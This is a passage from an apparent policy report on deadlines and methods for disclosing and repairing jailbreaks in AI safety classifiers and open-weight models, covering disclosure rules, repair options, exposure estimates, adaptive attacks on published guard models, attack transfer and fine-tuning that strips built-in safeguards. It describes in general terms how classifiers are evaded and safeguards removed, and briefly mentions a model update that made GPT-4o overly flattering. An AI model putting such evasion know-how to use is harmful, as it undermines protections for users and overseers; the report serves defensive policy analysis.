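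### Deadlines for repair and publication

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, follows a *90+30 policy*. A vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and users then have 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details. If the vendor releases a patch on day 47, for example, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, unless the vendor can deliver one within a 14-day grace period. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the vendor has 7 days and the grace period is 3.

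The deadline pressures vendors, and the extra 30 days are meant to get more patches installed. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, also describes an earlier delay, when a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that build on its code have not shipped it. Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025 of publicly listing newly reported flaws. Its *Reporting Transparency* page gives the vendor, product, report date and deadline. In early November 2026 the page still showed 90 days for new reports, so the team had not shortened its standard deadline in response to AI.

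The US cybersecurity agency CISA did shorten its deadlines. Its earlier rules usually gave federal agencies two weeks to repair a newly listed flaw that attackers were exploiting. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced those rules with a new directive and warned that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Deadlines now depend on four questions: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them total control. If all four answers are yes, an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the next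 major upgrade, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

Agencies have to meet these timelines from 7 December 2026, but they may not be able to. CyberScoop cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, with a median time of 43 days. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws needed repair within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

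Few jailbreaks would fall under the directive's shortest deadline. A public chatbot is exposed, and a script can automate the attack, but a jailbreak usually gives the attacker a forbidden answer rather than control of a computer. CISA's list also identifies flaws by their numbers in the public catalogue that included Proofpoint's spam filter, and most jailbreaks have no such number.

Medical device makers have longer because a bad repair could injure a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) sets two deadlines for flaws that pose an unacceptable risk of harm to patients. Within 30 days of learning of such a flaw, the manufacturer should tell customers, recommend temporary protections and have a plan for the repair. Within 60 days, it should have fixed the flaw, validated the fix and distributed it. The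 guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that meets both deadlines does not have to report the flaw separately to the FDA if it knows of no serious injuries or deaths from the flaw and takes part in an information-sharing organisation. Validation would matter just as much for a classifier that reads medical scans, because retraining it against one attack could make it miss tumours it used to find.

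### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the online portal, which passes each notification to the national response teams wherever the product is available. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. None of these deadlines limits how long the fix may take, but from December 2027 the Act will require manufacturers to repair flaws "without delay".

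The reporting deadline starts to run only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that a newly discovered flaw with no sign of malicious use does not have to be reported. If Skylight's bypass of Cylance's antivirus were discovered today, it would therefore not have to be reported until a criminal used it. The rule is harder to apply to chatbots. The Act covers a product's remote data processing as well as the software on the user's device, but it is unclear whether talking a chatbot into giving a weapon recipe counts as exploiting a vulnerability, since nobody's computer has been broken into.

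The AI Act sets its own deadlines for reporting "serious incidents" such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report one, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. These deadlines will matter little before December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice gives them between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak doesn't have to report it under these provisions until it contributes to such an incident.

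### Four kinds of repair

The quickest repair is to block the reported pattern. If a jailbreak depends on a particular sentence, an engineer can write a rule that rejects any prompt containing it and deploy the rule within hours. The rule causes few false alarms because hardly anyone types the sentence by accident. However, an attacker can often get around it by rewording the sentence.

Lowering the decision threshold is almost as quick and can stop attacks that nobody has reported. If a classifier blocks prompts that score above 0.3 instead of 0.5, it catches jailbreaks that had lowered their score to 0.4, but not those that had lowered it to 0.1. The change affects all users, because it also blocks more harmless prompts. Suppose 0.1% of harmless prompts score above 0.5 and 1% score above 0.3. On a service that receives 10 million harmless prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 10,000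 to 100,000 a day. A developer might accept that for a few days while preparing a better repair.

Retraining the classifier on variants of the attack typically takes days or weeks, because the developer has to generate the variants, train on them, and test the new version on harmless traffic and older attacks. The retrained classifier should catch rewordings that a fixed rule would miss, but it may also flag harmless requests that resemble the attack, as happened with the repair of Fable 5. Zhang and colleagues' retrained detector for web agents had a more extreme false alarm problem.

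The developer can also retrain the underlying model, so that the chatbot refuses the request even when the classifier lets it through. This can take months, but it could in principle protect against a whole class of attacks. However, the language models that Nasr and colleagues re-tested had learned to resist ready-made attacks and still failed against new ones. Retraining can also change unrelated behaviour, so the developer has to repeat its tests of usefulness and safety. For example, the chatbot may start refusing harmless questions, which is the equivalent of a false alarm from a classifier.

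A temporary measure can shorten the period of danger before a slower repair is finished. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, lets providers treat a flaw as less urgent if they make it unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. A chatbot developer could similarly ban accounts or switch off the feature that a jailbreak depends on.

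### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a repair can generalise from very few observed attacks. The researchers gave each defence a handful of examples of several known jailbreak strategies, then used a language model to write many more attacks in the same style, a step they called proliferation. They compared five ways of using the extra attacks, including writing text-matching rules, adding examples to a filter's instructions, and fine-tuning the filter (training it further) on the new material.

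Fine-tuning an input classifier worked best. Given only one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, about 0.2% and 3.3% would succeed afterwards. How well the defence worked depended heavily on the number and quality of the extra attacks the language model wrote.

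This is strong evidence that a developer can block more than the exact prompt in a report. It also supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave against Google's claim that jailbreaks need long-term repair, at least for techniques that resemble a known example. The gap between 240 and 15 shows how much protection weakens as attacks become less like the examples, and a skilled attacker whose old strategy is blocked will look for one that is even less like them.

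In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach on ten months of real, dated conversations that included both harmless requests and jailbreak attempts. A detector trained only once gradually became worse at recognising new jailbreaks. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They concluded that universal jailbreaks in ordinary use change slowly enough for a detector to keep up.

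Much of that traffic probably came from people reusing jailbreaks found online, which are easier to track than a specialist's private methods. A detector that produces its own labels also cannot learn from an attack it mistakes for a harmless request, so Piet and colleagues added a separate method to look for new kinds of jailbreak. Neither study gave expert attackers weeks to attack a classifier while it was being repaired, which would be the most relevant test for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

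### How often at least one bypass is open

Even if every repair works, attackers have a way in until it arrives. Suppose new bypasses appear at random at an average rate $r$, and each stays open for a time $w$. At any given moment, at least one is open if at least one appeared during the preceding period of length $w$. The expected number in that period is $rw$, and by the Poisson formula the chance of none is $e^{-rw}$. The share of the time during which at least one bypass is open is therefore

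$$1-e^{-rw}$$

The rates in this table are illustrative because developers do not generally publish how often serious bypasses of their classifiers appear or how long they last. A month counts as 30 days.

| Time each bypass stays open | One every three months | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 14 days | 14% | 37% | 86% |
| 43 days | 38% | 76% | over 99% |
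| 90 days | 63% | 95% | over 99% |

With one bypass a month, cutting the repair time from 14 days to 2 reduces the share of time the classifier is exposed from about 37% to about 6%. To reach 1%, the developer would have to close each bypass in about seven hours. If repairs took the 90 days that Project Zero allows, the classifier would be exposed nearly all the time, so a deadline that suits an operating system may be far too long for a chatbot's filter.

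If repair times vary, the formula still holds with $w$ as their average, so even one slow repair can greatly increase exposure. A developer that fixes nine bypasses in 2 days each but takes 122 days to fix the tenth has an average repair time of 14 days and is exposed 37% of the time.

The time $w$ also starts when an attacker could first use the bypass, whereas most deadlines start when the vendor hears of it. If attackers use a jailbreak for 12 days before anyone notices and the repair takes 2 more, $w$ is 14 days. Better monitoring could then shorten $w$ much more than faster retraining could.

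Bypasses also do not always appear independently. One new technique can produce many variants at once, which would mean fewer exposed periods but more working bypasses during each. The formula also does not distinguish a bypass that works for one simple question from one that works across a whole domain. Two days may be enough for an attacker who needs only one answer, and the attacker keeps that answer after the classifier is repaired.

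### Short and long embargoes

A blocked jailbreak can still lead attackers to variants that work, so lifting an embargo after a narrow repair may be too early, but waiting until the whole class of attack is gone might mean never lifting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour the older practice in software security, where embargoes lasted a few months and people who found a flaw could still tell other affected parties.

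EU rules on sharing reports between national response teams offer a partial model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the team that first receives a report may delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances. It may do so if the manufacturer expects to have a protective measure within 72 hours, but it must share the report if the measure does not arrive in time. It may also delay if the report contains enough information for someone to build an attack, but only until an effective measure is available.

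A jailbreak report nearly always contains enough to build an attack, because the prompt in it is the attack. It is hard to decide whether a narrow repair counts as "effective" when variants may still work. The embargo should last days if it does, but could last years if a repair must remove the whole class of attacks.

The exposure formula can be used to compare two effects of publication. Publication may increase $r$ by helping attackers find variants, and it may reduce $w$ by putting pressure on developers and helping others recognise the attack. Suppose a developer gets one bypass a month and takes 14 days to repair each. If early publication doubled the rate but cut the repair time to 5 days, the exposed time would fall from 37% to 28%. If the developer already repaired bypasses in 2 days and could not go faster, doubling the rate would raise the exposed time from 6% to 12%. Nobody appears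 to have measured either effect for classifiers, so deciding whether to publish early is a matter of judgement.

A short embargo on the general technique seems the better choice for a classifier that a company runs on its own servers, with a fixed limit in case the repair is late. Every affected developer would need a warning at the start, and the finder could withhold working prompts and dangerous answers for longer. A public list like Project Zero's would let outsiders see how long each repair took without learning how the jailbreak worked. Project Zero's extra 30 days are less necessary here because all users get the new version at once. Malware detectors on customers' computers and cameras in cars do need that time or more. Waiting longer will not get a repair to copies of a model that nobody will ever update.

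## Flaws in released model weights

A company that hosts a model can withdraw a bad version from everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and reports over 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

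If the owner of a copy never replaces it, its flaws are never patched. Suppose a new bypass appears every three months on average and all of them keep working. After a year, the chance that at least one works on that copy is about 98% ($1-e^{-4}$).

Release also changes how attackers search for flaws. To attack a hosted filter, they have to send prompts to a company that can log them and ban accounts. With the weights, they can use gradients and make as many attempts as they like on their own computers, where the publisher can't count attacks or notice a sudden increase. Hours of effort measured on a hosted system, with account bans and hidden scores, are therefore a poor guide to the effort needed on a downloaded one.

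The consequences of a flaw depend on what the developer publishes. Anyone who downloads a chatbot can delete a filter that came with it. A published safeguard classifier usually protects someone else's service, where an attacker can't remove it, but the attacker can download an identical copy and test inputs on it until one gets through.

### Published safeguard classifiers

Developers usually make these classifiers by training an existing language model further. Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is derived from Llama 4 Scout, according to a comparison of published classifiers in *AprielGuard* (2025). NVIDIA made one of its classifiers by training a small set of additional weights and merging them into Google's Gemma 3. SingGuard-NSFA, a set of four classifiers built on Qwen3.5 for AI agents, and Mistral's Shieldstral were both released in 2026.

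Some of these classifiers let the operator write the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for harms that change quickly and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. Shieldstral answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text promotes violence, and its score is the probability of "yes".

Safety classifiers with released weights score fairly high on ordinary tests. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports Mistral's own comparison, in which Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model both have an F1 score of 84.9% and Llama Guard 4 has 69.1%. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that get flagged.

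Classifiers differ more in accuracy on prompts written to deceive them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 1,445 test prompts covering 12 kinds of attack. The best classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of them correctly, and the worst 38.0%. The Llama Guard models let through 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

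These were fixed prompts, and an attacker with the weights can do much better. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), Llama Guard 4 recognised 91.7% of harmful prompts under a standard attack, but none of 50 under an adaptive white-box attack with the same budget. By the rule of three, it would probably catch fewer than 6% of such prompts in general. Llama Guard 3 fell from 100% to 2%. The paper promotes a rival detector, LADE, whose developers had a reason to want the others to fail, but LADE also missed 26 of the 50. The results also agree with *Claudini*, in which AI agents designed an attack that got past gpt-oss-safeguard-20B more often than the published methods did.

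An operator can make this harder by keeping its rules and thresholds secret, training its copy further, or adding a second classifier that it never publishes. The attacker then has only grey-box access and can't be sure that an attack developed on the public version will still work. SingGuard-NSFA makes such changes fairly easy, because an operator can add a category of risk by training a small component that takes the main model's internal values as input. The same components improved Llama Guard 3 by 17.6 F1 points on one multilingual test, according to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). That test used ordinary prompts, and the gain could be much smaller against an attacker who has practised on the public weights.

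### Attacks that carry over to hosted models

Attackers can also use published weights to prepare attacks on models they cannot download. In 2023, Zou and colleagues computed strings of text that made open models answer harmful requests, then tried them on closed models. The strings worked about two thirds of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2.

Later findings conflict just as much. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a single open model transferred at high rates to closed frontier models without adaptation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that jailbreaks do not transfer reliably to proprietary models, because the text that distracted the original model no longer distracts the new one, which then detects the harmful part of the request.

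Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, suggest how both results could be right. They found that transfer depends on how strongly a jailbreak works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They increased transfer by making the first model imitate the second.

If this holds generally, a developer's hosted model is most at risk when the developer publishes a close relative of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones. The release helps the developer less in finding flaws, because it already has white-box access to its own models, but it does help outside researchers, who may report what they find. A hosted model's owner can also block a transferred attack once it detects one, and the attacker still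 has to get past any separate classifier around the model.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Users can delete a published chatbot's external filters, leaving only the safeguards in its weights. Further training can remove these too, sometimes with a small number of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Unskilled attackers don't need to know how to do this, because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for anyone to download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

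Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove through further training. In 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that safeguards that had looked durable could fail after small changes to the test. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report safeguards withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but know of none that has withstood more than several hundred training steps in tests by other teams.

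The developers of some newer safeguards assumed that an attacker would have to fine-tune the model, and did not test them against well-known attacks that need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) ran those tests and found the safeguards vulnerable, although one combination of two safeguards held up better than the rest.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the advantage of filtering over methods applied after training at more than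 tenfold. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it discarded many harmless documents.

The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a general habit such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

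A safeguard that is ten times as resistant to fine-tuning may also be cheap to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If removing a safeguard costs $20, removing one that is ten times as durable costs $200, which would deter a casual user but hardly anyone planning a serious attack. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider that an open question.

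Filtering dangerous material out of training data suits safeguard classifiers even less than it suits chatbots. A classifier that has never seen anything about dangerous biology will probably be worse at recognising requests for such information. The publisher may therefore have to release a classifier that contains some of the knowledge it is meant to block.

### Testing the worst case before release

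A developer can test before release how dangerous an attacker could make a model. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

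OpenAI's fine-tuning tests apply the principle of adaptive attacks to a whole model, and they are much stronger evidence than a test of whether the unmodified model refuses. But the testers worked for OpenAI, and their result depends on the training methods and tools of 2025. OpenAI can't reverse the release if somebody later finds a better way to bring out the model's abilities. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

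The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* argues that the earlier worst-case estimate still holds for OpenAI's published classifier, because the company made it from gpt-oss without adding any data on biology or cybersecurity. This reasonably addresses one worry, that somebody will use the classifier as a chatbot. But the estimate doesn't measure how easily an attacker can get a harmful prompt past the classifier, which matters more to a company that relies on it.

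### Disclosure when nobody can recall the copies

A researcher who finds a disguise that gets almost any harmful request past a published classifier can tell the publisher, but the disguise may also work on classifiers that other people have made from the original. Some of those people may be anonymous or have moved on to other projects. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forms that Longpre and colleagues compared accept reports only about each company's own systems. The CERT Coordination Center, CISA and MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, accept reports about any system. Hugging Face, the CERT Coordination Center and MITRE are also partners in FLARE-AI, so one report could reach both a coordinator and Hugging Face's users, the largest audience for a warning.

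Sometimes the publisher of a flawed model no longer exists, so a researcher can't report the flaw to it. Lent and colleagues discuss a hypothetical medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. A researcher who finds a flaw in the implant can keep quiet or publish it, which informs patients who can do nothing about it. In practice, she may tell only an emergency response team or a trusted group. An abandoned classifier is an easier case, because an operator who hears of the flaw can switch to another product.

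An embargo on disclosing a flaw gives the publisher time to prepare a new version and warn its largest users, and it protects hosted models that share the flaw. It doesn't protect copies whose owners will never update. Suppose 60% of operators would install a new version within 30 days, another 10% within 90 days, and 30% never. Extending the embargo from 30 to 90 days after the new version's release would protect only the extra 10%, and meanwhile anyone with the weights could find the same flaw without being noticed. This favours a short embargo with a fixed end.

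A patch for a published classifier is usually a complete new set of weights that each operator has to download, test and install. Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M, a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, in July 2024. Within days, the security company Robust Intelligence found that a trivial formatting change raised the attack success rate from under 3% to nearly 100%, according to The Register. Meta began work on a fix. The successor, Llama Prompt Guard 2, appeared in April 2025 with changes intended to resist such manipulation, but anyone still running the original remained exposed.

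Attackers can also download the repaired version of a model and adapt their attack to it. In the test of published classifiers against an adaptive white-box attack, Prompt Guard 2 caught 61.3% of prompts under the standard attack and none under the adaptive one. The developers of LADE, the rival detector in that test, repaired it by adding examples of successful evasions, after which it caught 96% of the attacked prompts. When they adapted the attack to the repaired detector, it caught 48%. The original version caught only 24% under this stronger attack, so the repair still helped.

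While waiting for new weights, an operator can rewrite the rules of a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, block a known pattern, or put a second filter in front of the classifier. A patch is much less useful for a published chatbot, because malicious users choose which version to run and will keep the old one. A new version that refuses more requests still protects ordinary users from accidents.

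**Warning the makers of derived models.** Nobody has a reliable list of the makers to warn when a released model has a flaw. Hugging Face lets people state which model theirs derives from and displays the family tree, but they don't have to state it. Researchers have developed methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could fill some of the gaps. Even a complete list would show only which models might share a flaw. NVIDIA's classifier, for example, inherits most of its weights from Gemma 3, but its additional training could have removed a given weakness or introduced a new one, and only a test would show which weaknesses it has. Tse and colleagues note that when many products depend on a few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them at once, and a fix reaches a product only if its maker adopts it.

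**What model hosts can do.** A publisher on Hugging Face can link an old model's page to its replacement, and the site can disable a page. A host could also show a warning on every model listed as derived from a flawed one, which would reach new downloaders but not people who already have the files. Removing a model from one page leaves other users' copies online, as happened when the company Runway took down its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. Hosts hold so many models that they struggle to identify those that break their rules, and restrictions attached to an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

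An entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of vulnerabilities that includes a flaw in Proofpoint's spam filter, normally names a product and the affected versions. A published classifier can meet that requirement because each upload has its own version identifier, so a reproducible bypass of Prompt-Guard-86M could have had an entry much like Proofpoint's. Entries for ordinary bugs in the surrounding software are more straightforward. CVE-2025-32434, for example, describes a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, that let a malicious model file run code on the computer that loaded it. Installing a newer version of PyTorch fixes the flaw for every model.

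The catalogue is less suited to recording that users can train away a chatbot's refusals. Practically every set of published weights has this flaw, and no version is free of it, so an entry would resemble the CERT Coordination Center's note, which covers all classifiers trained by gradient descent. Automatic checks also have trouble with derived models, because merging or compressing a model changes its files, and a scanner that looks for the original's identifier will miss the copy.

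### Stricter release, staged release and openness

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, and that which side gains more depends largely on how easily defenders can act on the information. In software, disclosure tends to favour defenders because a vendor can often write a fix quickly and distribute it widely. But many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's inability to recognise a forged text, which nobody can fix quickly. They concluded that AI researchers should not simply copy the norms of software security.

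Their argument applies more strongly to published chatbots than to published classifiers. A company that uses a classifier to filter its own service wants the repair and can install it, so early warning helps. Someone misusing a downloaded chatbot wants to keep the flaw, and everyone else has to defend against whatever the chatbot helps that person do.

If developers can't rely on repairing a model after release, they have to be stricter before it. Tse and colleagues propose treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Under their scheme, a developer may publish the full weights only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for a version that somebody has maliciously retrained. The developer also considers who could misuse the model, where people will run it and how well society could absorb the harm. The scheme combines these factors through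 "holistic judgment" instead of a formula, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models and so has a commercial interest in how strict the limits are.

Releasing a model in stages lets developers fix flaws found early, before they publish the weights, which can't be undone. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered broader access, including through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But a few vetted partners will try far fewer attacks than the public, and they may not try the kinds of retraining that become possible once the weights are released. A developer can also keep part of the model on its own servers so that nobody else can run the model independently. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can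 easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in small models, and that communicating with the server slows the model down.

Supporters of open release ask how much danger it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk, and found that most existing studies of misuse had not made the comparison properly. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Both judgements concerned much weaker models than those of 2026, so they are better evidence for using this comparison than for releasing any particular model today.

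*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting weights would leave much of the problem unsolved, because researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. That is a good argument for guarding those services, but a company still has more control over a hosted model than over released weights, because it can inspect the training data customers send, close an account and withdraw the altered model.

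*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position and urges developers to invest in safeguards designed for open release. It cites TAR, a method for resisting tampering, as one promising approach, though it calls such methods early-stage. TAR was among the safeguards that proved vulnerable to simple attacks, so investing in safeguards can't yet replace caution about what to release.

Releasing a classifier's weights lets outsiders test it. Researchers discovered the low detection rates of the Llama Guard models because they could run the weights themselves. Users can also correct a weakness without waiting for the publisher. longform.social's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This permanence protects a small website from a supplier that raises its prices or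 closes the service, but it also keeps flawed copies in circulation.

Outsiders can scrutinise a model to some extent without its weights. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, and offered it only to vetted organisations through its own servers. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) identified a serious disparity in the detailed test results the company published. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. OpenAI can fix this for every user at once, and abusers cannot practise evading the classifier on a copy. Outsiders have to trust the company's figures, but publishing the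 weights would help less here than elsewhere, since possessing the images needed for a test is a crime in most countries.

### EU rules for open models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the model. This exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. All providers of such models must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against security threats.

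The exemption removes one of the few formal ways a warning could reach the makers of derived models. These makers seldom take on the original provider's duties, because someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Turning a language model into a safeguard classifier normally takes a tiny fraction of that, and a classifier that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" may not count as a general-purpose model at all.

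For the most advanced open models, the Code of Practice has most of its effect before publication. Its remedies for an unacceptable risk include restricting access and withdrawing the model, but neither affects copies that people have already downloaded. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for someone deactivating a model's safeguards, which a developer that publishes weights should assume will happen.
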